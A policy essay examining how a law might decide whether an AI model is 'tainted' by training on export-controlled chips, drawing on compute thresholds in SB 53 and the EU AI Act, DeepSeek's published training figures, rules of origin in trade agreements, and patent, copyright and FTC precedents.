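California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications" of the model. The wording doesn't mention compute used for synthetic data or experiments, so a developer could reasonably leave both out.

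The compute threshold in California's SB 53 helps determine which companies must explain how they manage serious risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes duties to write governance frameworks and report safety incidents, under a law aimed chiefly at developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis for the California Assembly called the approach "light-touch". A company that overcounts its compute may have to publish some documents it could have avoided. Under a taint rule, it could lose the right to sell its model, so it would contest every doubtful operation.

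### A third of the original is a quarter of the whole

The European and American fractions compare later training with the original model, while the compute share compares controlled training with the whole model, including the later training. If the base model took *b* operations and the later training took *m*, the later training's share of the whole is m ÷ (b + m).

A modification that uses one-third as much compute as the original model's training accounts for 25% of the combined total, and one that uses 25% as much accounts for 20%. If a government copied the European figure into a taint rule as "one-third of all training compute", a modification could use up to 50% of the original's compute before reaching the limit, instead of one-third.

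The figures also have no connection with chips. The European test decides who must document a modified model, and the American allowances decided how much fine-tuning could go ahead without further permission. In both cases the later training could run on any hardware, so these rules give no reason to set the limit for taint at 25% or one-third.

### Four ways to set the threshold

A government could treat a model as tainted if controlled chips supplied any of its compute, more than a set share of it, more than a set absolute amount, or more than a set share when the model is also large enough. The table applies invented thresholds to four models, with synthetic data included.

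| Model | Controlled / total (units) | Any use | Share above 25% | More than 2 controlled units | Share above 25% and total of at least 5 units |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 3.0 / 10.01 | Tainted | Tainted | Tainted | Tainted |
| Small model trained only on controlled chips | 0.05 / 0.05 | Tainted | Tainted | Not tainted | Not tainted |
| Very large model | 20 / 200 | Tainted | Not tainted | Tainted | Not tainted |
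| Model with one brief controlled run | 0.00001 / 10 | Tainted | Not tainted | Not tainted | Not tainted |

An **any use** rule is the simplest to state and avoids most arguments about counting, but it treats a ten-second run on controlled chips the same as a year of training. Developers would also have to prove that no controlled chip was ever used, which may be impossible if they rent computers or buy data.

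A test based on share fits the ordinary idea of a product of something, since it depends on whether controlled chips did a substantial part of the work. But it treats small and large models alike. The small model in the table is tainted and the very large one is not, even though the small model used only 0.25% as much controlled compute.

**An absolute amount** deals with that problem and needs no denominator. California's SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, would have used one for derived models. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning another covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold did not depend on the size of the original. The disadvantage for taint is that a fixed limit gradually lets through more capable models as developers learn to do more with each operation.

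A share test with a minimum size exempts small developers, for whom the paperwork would be out of proportion to any danger. It does not cover a very large model if the developer had enough uncontrolled chips to keep the controlled share below the threshold.

If the purpose is to stop developers from gaining much from controlled chips, the absolute amount is the best of the four, because it measures how much they used. A share is better if the purpose is to avoid penalising a developer who trained the model mostly on other hardware. The two can be combined, so that a model is tainted if it exceeds either limit. That would catch the very large model, but the rule would still need a minimum size to exempt the small one.

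### Diluting a share

A developer can lower the controlled share of training compute by adding uncontrolled compute, without using controlled chips any less. The hypothetical model used 10.01 units of compute, 3.0 of them on controlled chips. If the developer adds 1.99 uncontrolled units, the total rises to 12.0 and the controlled share falls to exactly 25%, although controlled compute is still 3.0 units.

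Diluting the controlled share with about two more units of uncontrolled training would add about $8 million to a $100 million project, at the invented budget's rate of $4 million per unit. The developer might spend that money on more pretraining, which could improve the model. The developer could also reach 25% by cutting about two-thirds of a unit of controlled work, or by moving half a unit to uncontrolled chips, which would leave the total unchanged. A developer short of time or suitable software might still prefer to dilute.

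The extra compute does not have to be useful. The European counting rule includes compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, so the developer could use two units of compute on uncontrolled chips to generate text, then delete almost all of it. This is harmless under the AI Act, where a higher total can only bring a provider closer to the threshold. When the same rule is used to calculate a share, however, extra uncontrolled compute benefits the developer by lowering the share done on controlled chips.

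Dilution is more expensive if experiments count. The model then has 7.0 controlled units out of 14.01, and lowering the share to 25% takes another 13.99 uncontrolled units, or about $56 million. But the wider definition gives the developer more places to put the extra compute, because an official would find it hard to say that an uncontrolled experiment was pointless.

Officials could refuse to count operations on uncontrolled chips that did not improve the model, or cap them at the amount an efficient developer would have needed. Either rule requires a judgment about how the model should have been trained. An absolute limit on compute from controlled chips avoids the problem because compute from uncontrolled chips does not count toward it.

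### Whether compute measures contribution

Measuring training by share assumes that every operation contributes equally to the finished model. DeepSeek has published enough about two of its models to test this assumption. V3 is a general-purpose model, and R1, which solves problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, was built from V3's base model. The figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and all the chips were Nvidia H800s.

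| Work | Thousand chip-hours | Share of combined total |
|---|---:|---:|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664 | 90.8% |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119 | 4.1% |
| V3 post-training | 5 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero reinforcement learning | 101 | 3.4% |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5 | 0.2% |
| R1 training | 41 | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **2,935** | **100%** |

The R1 work took 147,000 chip-hours, 5.0% of the combined total. More than two-thirds of those hours went into R1-Zero, a separate model that DeepSeek trained first. If R1-Zero is excluded as an experiment, along with V3's own post-training, the share for R1's later training and data creation falls to 1.6%. The figures leave out earlier research on V3 and the tests of a smaller model that DeepSeek ran on A100 chips to prepare for R1.

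That small share of chip time accompanied a large change in some abilities. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 36.2 for V3 to 65.9 for R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it rose from 59.1 to 71.5. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 88.5 to 90.8, and R1 did slightly worse than V3 at following precise instructions.

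If V3's pretraining had run on uncontrolled chips and the R1 training on controlled ones, R1 would have fallen well below a 25% limit and counted as untainted. Yet a customer who wanted a programming assistant would have been paying largely for what the training on controlled chips added. Part of the improvement comes from the long reasoning R1 writes before it answers, which takes more computing with each use, but R1 learned to reason that way in the R1 training.

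The last 5% of the compute should not be credited with most of the model, because reinforcement learning could not have started from random weights and works better on a well-trained base. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, in a family of small research models with 20 million parameters, those with more pretraining tended to reach a higher ceiling in reinforcement learning. Each stage depends on the other, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Compute is therefore a poor measure of what each chip contributed, though it fairly measures how heavily a developer relied on its chips.

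R1 is also nearly two years old, and developers have since put more effort into later training. Few of them publish chip-hours by stage, so the recent evidence comes mainly from theory and small experiments. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that pretraining should receive the largest part of a fixed budget. In its model, the best share for reinforcement learning grows when pretraining improves or when the worked examples used for fine-tuning contain more errors. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* compares budgets that give reinforcement learning 20%, 50% and 80% of the compute left after pretraining.

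If reinforcement learning grew from 5% of a typical model's compute to 30%, a developer that used controlled chips only for that stage would go from well below a 25% limit to above it. The limit would become stricter without any change in the law. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report total operations and how they divided them among model size, generation, updates and feedback. A regulator could ask for the same breakdown by type of chip, and recalculate the share if it later changed what it counts.

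## Training in several stages and several countries

A developer that trains a model from start to finish can add up its own computing operations. If a company in another country then trains the weights further, a rule has to specify how much of the earlier computing counts towards the new model. Carmakers have a similar problem with engines and gearboxes that contain foreign parts, and trade agreements deal with it in several ways.

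### Adding up work across borders

An ordinary origin rule considers the work done in one country. Cumulation lets a producer count inputs from certain other countries as if they were local. The European Commission's *Cumulation*, a guide for traders, distinguishes three types:

- **Bilateral cumulation** involves two partners. A factory in a partner country can treat EU cloth as its own, and an EU factory can do the same with the partner's cloth.
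- **Diagonal cumulation** involves more countries, provided they all have trade agreements with the same rules of origin. S-GE, the Swiss export-promotion organisation, gives the example of Switzerland, the EU and Ukraine, which have been able to combine materials in this way since 2019.
- **Full cumulation** also counts work done on materials that have not yet qualified as originating anywhere.

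Inama (2018) compares diagonal and full cumulation under a rule that requires 40% added value in *Cumulation, value tolerance and absorption rule*. With diagonal cumulation, a material must reach 40% in country A before a producer in country B can count it, whereas with full cumulation, 20% in A and 20% in B are enough. Britain and the EU use a two-party version of full cumulation. It covers both the value of processing and particular operations, such as combing textile fibres, according to the UK government's guidance, *General rules to determine the origin of your products*.

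The WCO's *Study on Accumulation/Cumulation* (2024) examined 398 trade agreements and found only 21 without any cumulation. Bilateral cumulation was the most common type, with 148 agreements.

A rule on controlled chips would need something like full cumulation, which would add up the controlled work a developer had spread over several countries. In the hypothetical model, synthetic data generation in country B accounts for 10% of the computing, and reinforcement learning in country C accounts for 20%. If officials compared each country's contribution with a 25% limit separately, both would pass, although together they come to 30%. Traders welcome cumulation because it helps their goods qualify for a lower duty, but developers would dislike it because it could put their models over the limit.

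Allied governments could still use cumulation as a concession by agreeing to treat controlled chips in one another's territory as uncontrolled. If country B belonged to the group and country C did not, the hypothetical model's share would fall from 30% to 20%. The European Commission allows cumulation only between countries with identical origin rules. The same condition would make sense here, because governments could not combine B's and C's figures if B left synthetic data out of its count and C included it.

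### The dispute over car parts

Absorption, which trade lawyers also call roll-up, means treating an intermediate product that passes an origin test as wholly qualifying when it goes into the next product. Tracing means counting the actual amount of foreign or restricted content at every later stage. The United States, Mexico and Canada have disagreed since 2021 about which method applies to cars.

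USMCA raised the regional content required of passenger cars to 75%, from 62.5% under NAFTA. Certain core parts, including the engine, transmission, steering system and any advanced battery, must also qualify by themselves. A carmaker may treat all of these as a single part when it does that calculation, according to USTR's *Report to Congress on the Operation of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026). (USTR is the Office of the United States Trade Representative.)

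A hypothetical car has a net cost of $20,000. Its core parts are worth $10,000 and contain $2,000 of foreign materials, so they have 80% regional content and pass. The rest of the car contains another $4,000 of foreign materials. Under absorption, only the $4,000 counts as foreign, and the car qualifies with 80% regional content. Under tracing, the $2,000 in the core parts also counts, and the car fails with 70%.

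The United States argued for tracing because it considered the core-parts requirement separate from the requirement for the whole car, and held that the special calculation rules for core parts applied only to the core-parts requirement. Mexico and Canada argued that once the core parts had qualified, their full value carried over into the calculation for the car. Mexico asked for a dispute panel in January 2022, and Canada joined a week later.

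The panel sided with Mexico and Canada on December 14, 2022. According to *USMCA Joint Review* (2026), a tracker by the trade-compliance association ICPA, the panel found their interpretation consistent with the agreement's wording and relied partly on what American negotiators had communicated before it took effect. The panel also faulted the United States for approving carmakers' transition plans only on a condition the agreement did not contain.

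*USTR sticks to USMCA auto rules interpretation despite panel verdict* (Fortnam, 2024) reported that the United States had made clear it did not intend to comply with the ruling. Mexico's economy secretary, Marcelo Ebrard, said in October 2025 that the ruling had still not been fully implemented. In July 2026 USTR told Congress that the three governments had yet to agree on a solution. It warned that the Mexican and Canadian reading could mean 10 to 20% less North American content per vehicle. This range deserves some caution because some of the data behind it are confidential and USTR lost the case. But absorption does let more foreign material into a qualifying car, as the invented example shows.

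The dispute is now part of a larger negotiation. On July 1, 2026, the United States declined to renew USMCA in its current form, which led to annual reviews. ICPA found no legal change to the car rules by late July, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, expected the harder questions about cars to continue into 2027. *El 'blindaje' de las autopartes mexicanas ante el T-MEC* (De Luna, 2026) reported that Mexico's parts industry maintains that the required regional content of core parts is not under negotiation. In September, *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?* (Baker Pineda, 2026) described Mexico as close to an interim deal. Mexico was still hoping for one by mid-December, according to *Canada and Mexico Are Cutting Separate Deals With Trump* (Global Rift, 2026).

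The panel interpreted a treaty and did not have to decide which method was better policy, so its ruling gives no reason to prefer absorption for AI models. The dispute does show that leaving the choice unclear can be expensive, since carmakers have planned factories for years without knowing how the United States will count an engine.

### Two lineages under a 25% limit

A car that needs 75% regional content may have up to 25% foreign content. A 25% limit on controlled computing would work the same way, with controlled operations in place of foreign materials. The table shows two invented lineages, each with a base model and a derived model. A unit is again 10^24 operations, and a model with a controlled share of exactly 25% passes.

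| Lineage | Base model (controlled / total) | Further training (controlled / total) | Share with absorption | Share with tracing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Base passes | 2 / 10 | 4 / 10 | 4 / 20 = 20% | 6 / 20 = 30% |
| Base fails | 3 / 10 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 40 = 25% | 3 / 40 = 7.5% |

A base model with 2 controlled units out of 10 is below the limit. With absorption, it counts as clean, so the 2 units are left out of the next calculation and the derived model passes. With tracing, the 2 units still count, and the derived model is tainted. Two developers could therefore do identical work and get different results because only one had its base model approved halfway through.

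A base with 3 controlled units out of 10 fails, and under absorption all 10 units then count as controlled, including the 7 that ran on other chips. The developer needs 30 units of clean training to bring the controlled share down to 25%. With tracing, 2 units would have been enough, because 3 ÷ 12 is also 25%. At the $4 million per unit assumed earlier, the clean training would cost $120 million under absorption and $8 million with tracing.

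Under absorption, a developer benefits from keeping each stage just within the limit. Suppose a base model has a controlled share of 25% and counts as clean. The developer can then train it further entirely on controlled chips until the added training makes up 25% of the total. If the result also counts as clean, the developer can repeat the process. The model passes at every stage, although its true controlled share reaches 44% after two stages, 58% after three and 76% after five.

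A developer saves copies of its weights throughout training and could present any of them as a finished base model. Carmakers have less freedom to do this, because an engine is a distinct product with its own origin rule. A rule that allows absorption would need to define an intermediate product more strictly, for instance as a model that the developer has published or sold to an unrelated company.

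Tracing gives the same result however the developer divides the work. A developer can improve that result by using fewer controlled operations, but also by adding clean ones, so the dilution problem remains. Absorption is stricter about dilution when there is a failed base, because diluting it takes fifteen times as many clean operations.

Absorption also magnifies disagreements about which computing to count. The failing base in the table is the hypothetical model as it leaves country C, with 3 of its 10 units of computing controlled. After the brief fine-tune in country D, its controlled share is 99.9% with absorption and 30% with tracing. If the one unit used to generate synthetic data did not count, the model would leave C with 2 controlled units out of 9, or 22%, and pass. Its share after the fine-tune would then fall to zero with absorption, but only to 22% with tracing.

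The main argument for absorption is that it requires less information. A company that buys an engine needs to know only that the engine qualifies, so the supplier can keep its costs secret. Tracing requires every supplier to pass on a figure. That is a serious burden in car manufacturing, where each car has thousands of parts from several tiers of suppliers, but most AI models have only a few ancestors. Tracing should therefore be practical for AI models if their developers kept records, and it measures the use of controlled chips much more accurately than absorption does.

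A government could also combine the methods. The most lenient combination would clear passing bases completely but trace the content of failing ones, making the shares in the table 20% and 7.5%. Tracing passing bases and treating failing ones as wholly controlled would make them 30% and 25%.

### Naming one decisive stage

Both methods require officials to add up the computing used in training. A government could avoid this by naming a single stage that decides a model's status, as customs authorities have done for computer chips.

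A chip factory builds many circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer. One step, diffusion, adds small amounts of another element to selected areas to change how they conduct electricity. Workers then cut up the wafer, package the chips and test them, often in a different country. In 1989, European law gave goods the origin of the country where the last substantial operation took place. *Commission Regulation (EEC) No 288/89*, issued that year, specified that for integrated circuits this operation was diffusion.

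The European Commission reasoned that diffusion was technically sophisticated, required great precision, depended on a large investment in research and gave the circuit "all its functional capabilities". It considered assembly and testing so much less important that they could not confer origin even when a company did both in the same place.

Japanese chipmakers had a strong interest in the result. Tech Monitor reported that only NEC among them fabricated chips in the European Community, at a plant in Scotland. Fujitsu assembled chips in Ireland, and Toshiba and Hitachi did so in West Germany. The outlet wrote that the companies were expected to conclude they had to build fabrication plants in Europe. A rule of this kind mainly encourages companies to move the stage that determines origin.

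The EU appears to have relaxed its position since then. The Trade Hub's *Electronic integrated circuits*, a commercial database entry, lists semiconductor assembly among the operations that can now confer non-preferential origin.

The place of fabrication became important again in April 2025, when China imposed retaliatory tariffs on American goods. On April 11 the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association advised importers to declare a chip's origin as the location of its wafer fabrication plant, whether or not the chip was packaged. According to *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025), the association based this advice on the customs rule that a product must change its four-digit tariff heading to gain a new origin. Packaging does not change the heading, because bare and packaged chips both fall under heading 8542. Geopolitechs' *The Impact of the Tariff War on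 China’s Semiconductor Market* explains that the notice also addressed speculation that partly assembling chips in a third country could avoid the tariffs.

American companies that outsourced fabrication would escape the Chinese tariffs, as Baptista and Pan (2025) reported in *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs*. Chinese customs treats a chip designed in California and fabricated in Taiwan as Taiwanese, though the American direct product rule may still apply to it.

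### Could pretraining be the decisive stage?

Pretraining resembles diffusion in chipmaking in some ways. It usually takes more computing than any other stage, and it needs expertise and expensive equipment that few companies have. A rule based only on where the pretraining chips were located would be easy to apply, because officials would need records from only that stage and could ignore disputes about synthetic data, experiments and failed runs.

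The comparison between pretraining and chip fabrication is weaker on the point that mattered most to the European Commission in 1989. A chip can do everything it was designed to do once fabrication is complete, and packaging only protects and connects it. But a pretrained model gains more abilities in later training, as DeepSeek's R1 did in programming.

The hypothetical model, pretrained on uncontrolled chips, would be untainted under this rule. It would remain untainted even if its developer increased reinforcement learning in country C from 2 to 10 units, although controlled chips would then do 61% of the counted computing and pretraining would account for only 39%. A developer with a limited supply of controlled chips could save them for the later stages, where they might improve the product most.

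If a government made reinforcement learning the decisive stage instead, a model pretrained entirely on controlled chips would not be covered as long as the developer did the smaller final stage elsewhere. The government could also count both stages and treat a model as tainted if either ran on controlled chips. The hypothetical model would then be tainted, but so would a model with a minute of reinforcement learning on a controlled chip, unless the rule set a minimum amount. To apply that minimum, officials would again have to measure computing.

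Pretraining also has less clear boundaries than diffusion, a physical process that takes place in a factory. Developers often continue pretraining an existing model on newer or more specialised text. If a company did this with 0.1 units on uncontrolled chips, it could argue that the decisive stage had taken place on those chips. Developers may also mix reinforcement learning into earlier training, and a company could then call the combined stage pretraining or reinforcement learning, whichever suited it.

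A fixed list can become outdated, as the one in NAFTA's car rules did. Negotiators in the early 1990s listed the parts whose foreign content carmakers had to count, and any part not on the list counted as North American wherever it came from. As cars acquired new kinds of parts, more and more foreign content fell outside the list, according to USTR, and USMCA abolished the rule. A law that named pretraining in 2026 could become outdated faster, because training methods change more quickly than cars. Pretraining might work as a temporary criterion if it were reviewed every year or two, but it is a poor permanent one.

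### One training run in several countries

A decisive-stage rule assumes that each stage takes place in one location. Prime Intellect, an AI company in San Francisco, has trained models using computers in several locations during a single stage.

Computers on three continents pretrained copies of *INTELLECT-1*, a 10-billion-parameter model released in late 2024. Each site trained its copy for about a hundred steps. The system then averaged the changes from all the sites, and every copy continued from the result. Because each new set of weights combined contributions from every participating site, a test based on the last substantial transformation cannot identify a single country of origin.

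For *INTELLECT-2*, a model described in a May 2025 technical report, the company divided up reinforcement learning instead. Training started from QwQ-32B, a model published by the Chinese company Alibaba. Contributors around the world used their own chips to generate attempts at mathematical and programming problems. Other computers checked the attempts, updated the weights and sent new versions back to the contributors. The finished model was slightly better than QwQ-32B at mathematics and programming.

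An official could give *INTELLECT-2* several origins. China is plausible because the base model came from there and changed only slightly. The contributors' countries have a claim if generating attempts counts as training, and the location of the computers that updated the weights has a claim if it does not. The United States is the obvious choice if the company's headquarters matter. "Place of training" could therefore mean at least three things:

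**The location of the chips** is where the computation happened. This fits the ordinary meaning of where something is made, and data centers keep records of their jobs. But developers can move a run between data centers overnight, and a run spread across ten countries has ten locations.

**The location of the staff** is where people designed the model and decided how to train it. Customs considered working hours when it ruled on AvePoint's software, so there is some precedent. But engineers in four countries may supervise the same run, and a team can direct chips on another continent.

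Using **the company's seat** as the test gives a model a single origin that officials can look up. American chip controls already use this test. It works less well when the developer is a group of volunteers or universities, and it doesn't show which chips the developer used.

Under a taint rule, the chips matter more than the staff or the company's seat, and the chips' location matters only if it affects whether they are controlled. A government could treat a chip as controlled in one country but not in another, or make its status depend on who rents it. Officials would then have to establish each chip's status at the time of use before they could add up the operations in the usual way. A compute share works equally well whether the training runs simultaneously or in stages.

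A decisive-stage rule is much harder to adapt. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model had split pretraining, with 4 units on uncontrolled chips in country A and 3 on controlled chips in a fifth country, E. The decisive stage would be 43% controlled. The rule would need a limit on the controlled share of pretraining to determine whether that was too much, but naming one stage was meant to avoid calculating shares.

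### Merged models

Developers can combine two models of the same design by averaging their weights. This usually works best when both were trained from the same earlier model, which makes it more complicated to account for the combined model's origin.

Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 6 units on uncontrolled chips and makes two copies. It trains copy X with 3 more units on controlled chips and copy Y with 3 more units on uncontrolled chips, then averages them. X has a controlled share of 33% and fails a 25% limit, while Y has no controlled computing at all. The merged model's share depends on how officials count the shared base:

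| Method | Base counted once | Base counted twice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tracing | 3 / 12 = 25% | 3 / 18 = 17% |
| Absorption | 9 / 12 = 75% | 9 / 18 = 50% |

The base should count once, as it would have under the AI Diffusion Rule, because the company trained it only once. Otherwise a developer could lower the share by merging many clean copies of the same base, each adding 6 units to the total without any new pretraining.

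Absorption also classifies the base inconsistently here. X is tainted, so all its ancestry, including the base, counts as controlled. Y is clean, so its ancestry, including the same base, counts as uncontrolled. When the base counts once, the table treats it as controlled, but treating it as uncontrolled would be just as logical and would give 25%. Tracing avoids the contradiction because it follows operations, and each operation ran on one kind of chip.

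The company could also average the models unequally, giving Y's weights nine times as much influence as X's, and argue that the merged model is only one-tenth X. But that proportion does not show how many of X's abilities survived the merge. Officials would do better to count all of X's training, as the European Commission does under the AI Act.

### Parts trained separately

Some models are built from parts of separately trained models. In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta trained copies of a language model on different subjects, such as mathematics and programming, and combined the specialised parts into one larger model. Further training taught the combined model which parts to use for each token. Different companies could train the specialised copies in different countries, without the constant communication that a shared training run needs.

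A model built this way is more like a car than an averaged model is, because its parts remain distinguishable and important ones can be tested separately, as USMCA does with engines. Suppose a developer uses 3 units to train the original model, 2 for each of three specialised copies and 1 to train the combination. Only the programming copy uses controlled chips. The controlled share of the whole model is 2 units out of 10, or 20%, which is within a 25% limit. The programming copy took 5 units, including the 3 for the original model, so its controlled share is 40% and it fails.

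A separate test for parts would make sense if officials were worried about a particular ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities, and could tell which part supplied it. Often they could not, because the final training changes how the parts work together, and a part trained on programming may also help with mathematics. For a general limit on controlled computing, a share calculated for the whole model is easier to defend.

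Shares can look strange for very small parts, such as an adapter, which is a file of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. If a company uses 0.02 units on controlled chips to train an adapter for a clean base of 10 units, the controlled share is 100% for the adapter alone and 0.2% for the adapter and base together. The combined figure is more sensible because the adapter does nothing by itself. But a customer who already has the base will download only the adapter, so officials using the combined figure would have to judge that file as part of a model the seller never delivered.

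## How far a restriction follows a model

The owner of a model made with controlled computing may fine-tune it, another company may train a new model on its answers, and a third may build a phone app around it. Officials can trace the controlled computing into all of these, but tracing provides no rule for where a restriction should end. Patent, copyright and consumer law have each had to decide how far the consequences of a forbidden input extend, and they set very different limits.

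### Material change in patent law

A process patent covers a way of making something. Until 1988 a manufacturer could use a process patented in the United States abroad and import the results, and the patent owner's only remedy was to ask the International Trade Commission to exclude the goods. Congress then added section 271(g) to the patent statute, which makes it an infringement to import, sell or use a product "made by" the patented process. Like a direct product rule, section 271(g) depends on how the maker produced the goods, regardless of what they contain.

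A product no longer counts as made by the process once later processes have "materially changed" it or it has become "a trivial and nonessential component of another product".

The main decision on material change is *Eli Lilly and Company v. American Cyanamid Company* (1996), by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases. Lilly sold the antibiotic cefaclor and had bought a patent on a process for making an intermediate chemical, compound 6. An Italian manufacturer used that process, then turned compound 6 into cefaclor in four more steps. Three American companies obtained the drug to sell as a generic, and Lilly asked for an injunction to block its import.

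The four steps were fairly routine, but they replaced or removed chemical groups at three positions on the molecule. One change made the drug more potent, and another made it work when swallowed. Compound 6 had no significant use as an antibiotic. The court found that Lilly would probably lose because the structure and properties had both changed significantly. It was ruling only on a preliminary injunction and declined to define in general which changes are material.

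Lilly had proposed a different test. It argued that selling cefaclor exploited the patented process, however much the chemistry had changed, because cefaclor was the only product of compound 6 on the American market. The court conceded that the argument had "considerable appeal" but rejected it. Under Lilly's test, ten complex reactions would have made no more difference than four simple ones. Compound 6 could also have become "materially different" from cefaclor simply because somebody began selling another drug made from it. In *Energizer*, by contrast, the planned use of the flashlight parts was a main reason for finding no transformation.

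Two more tests come from a Senate committee report on the 1988 law. Under the first, a change is material if it alters the product's "basic utility". Grinding granules into powder or converting a chemical into a salt usually would not do so. Under the second, a product still counts as made by the patented process if there was no commercially viable way to make it without that process. Cefaclor did not count as made by the patented process under this test because another method existed, even though the Italian company did not use it.

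Courts treat the report only as guidance. Judge Randall Rader agreed with the result in the Lilly case but not with the reasoning on material change. He complained that lobbyists had filled the committee reports with advice to judges that Congress never debated.

The viability test is still worth borrowing for AI models, because it depends on whether the restricted input made a real difference. The hypothetical developer did 7 of its first 10 units of training on uncontrolled chips and could probably have done the other 3 on them too, so the model would pass. A model too large to train on any available cluster of uncontrolled chips would fail, however much its developer later changed it. But officials would have to decide what was commercially viable for a particular company in a particular year, and the answer would change as uncontrolled chips improved.

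### Small but essential parts

The second exception came up in *Hughes Aircraft Co. v. National Semiconductor Corp.* (Northern District of California, 1994). General Motors had put allegedly infringing chips into car radios, ignition modules, airbag systems and anti-theft devices. It argued that the chips were a tiny part of a car and that its subsidiary had made them several steps earlier in the supply chain.

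The judge agreed that the chips were a small part but refused to find them trivial and nonessential as a matter of law. The Senate report gave the example of a shock absorber made by an infringing process, which would still count as a product of that process after being installed in a car. General Motors won anyway, because the judge concluded that Congress had aimed the law at goods made abroad and had not meant it to cover a domestic company that built a domestic supplier's part into its product.

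According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's podcast *Conductive Discussions* (2021), the Senate report also mentions chips. The law applies if the product cannot do its job without the chip, even if the chip costs almost nothing compared with the whole product. A 25% value test, by contrast, would exempt the same chip because it is cheap.

Ropes & Gray calls the boundaries of this exception unclear. The best indication of what Congress wanted to exclude is in an earlier House report, which Rader quotes. The committee feared that, without some limit, the seller of a car could be liable because its steel came from ore mined by a patented process, or because such a process was used to make the reflective coating on its rear-view mirror.

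### Information is not "made"

Both exceptions require a product. In *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that section 271(g) covers only manufactured physical goods.

Housey owned patents on a method of screening drugs. A laboratory applies a substance to two lines of cells, one of which produces more of a certain protein, to see whether the substance activates or inhibits that protein. Housey claimed that Bayer infringed the patents by bringing research data from the method into the United States and by selling drugs that the method had identified. Housey lost on both claims because data are not a manufactured product and the screening had identified the drugs without manufacturing them.

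The first part of the ruling would exclude AI models, because weights are information. The Federal Circuit later relied on *Bayer* in *ClearCorrect*, when it held that digital models of teeth were not "articles". A government that borrowed the wording of section 271(g) for a taint rule would therefore have to specify that weights count as a product.

The second part is a reason to leave experiments out of the compute share. The hypothetical developer's experiments and failed runs resemble Housey's screening, because they informed the staff but did not produce the weights.

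Generating synthetic data is harder to dismiss in this way. *Bayer AG v. Housey Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, a summary in a Berkeley law journal, notes that the statute can cover products that the patented process did not make directly, and contrasts the case with *Bio-Technology General v. Genentech*. In *Genentech*, the patented process made a plasmid, a ring of DNA that bacteria use as instructions for making human growth hormone. The Federal Circuit treated the hormone as a product of that process, although it is an entirely different material from the plasmid. A synthetic dataset plays a similar role in training because it shapes the weights without becoming part of them.

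### A model as an imported article

English copyright law restricts imports too. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty sued Stability AI, the developer of the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had abandoned its claim that Stability infringed copyright directly, which left the claim about imports. Getty argued that bringing the model's weights into the United Kingdom was unlawful because making them there would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026).

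For this claim to succeed, the model had to be both an "article" and an "infringing copy". Stability replied that an article must be a physical object, and that something containing no copy cannot be an infringing copy.

In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Stability's first argument, holding that an article can be "an electronic copy stored in intangible form" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). This is the opposite of the holding in *ClearCorrect*, and the law firm Latham & Watkins considers it an apparent departure from EU copyright principles as well. A similar reading of "article" would let a government treat a downloaded model as an import.

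Stability won on its second argument. The judge found that Stable Diffusion does not store any of Getty's works. Although the photographs had influenced the weights during training, she wrote that the "model weights are not themselves an infringing copy," in a paragraph quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Her reasoning would defeat any claim based on chips, as the American de minimis test does. One can argue that a model retains something of its training images, but it clearly does not retain a processor.

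The ruling may be overturned on appeal. On 16 December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the same High Court judge allowed Getty to appeal on all its grounds. She called the issue a pure question of law on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", and said it could affect software in general. The law firm Hogan Lovells still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. If Getty wins because the appeal judges decide that how Stability made the weights is what matters, English law will have a made-with rule for models, though one about photographs.

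According to the December decision, all versions of the disputed models had also been retired. Getty had filed its case in 2023. A taint rule that depended on litigation this long would often settle a model's status only after its developer had stopped offering it.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone furthest in extending a restriction from an input to the resulting model. When a company has collected personal data unlawfully, the FTC has sometimes required it to destroy both the data and whatever it built with them, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

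According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the first such order came in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. It covered algorithms or equations that "originated, in whole or in part," from the data. The better-known order, issued against Everalbum in 2021, was the first to refer to models. Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever and had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete all "Affected Work Product" within 90 days and to confirm this in a sworn statement.

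The order defined affected work product as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. The definition sets no minimum share, so one user's face among millions of properly obtained images would be enough. It also makes no exception for material change. A model that was trained further would still be covered, because it would still have been developed in part using that data.

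A definition this broad is workable because the order applies to so few people. It binds Everalbum, its successors, its staff, and others who act in concert with them and have received notice. It would probably not bind a customer who had bought the software earlier and had no further connection with the company. The same definition in a general law on controlled chips would apply to everyone, including developers who did not know what hardware an ancestor of their model ran on.

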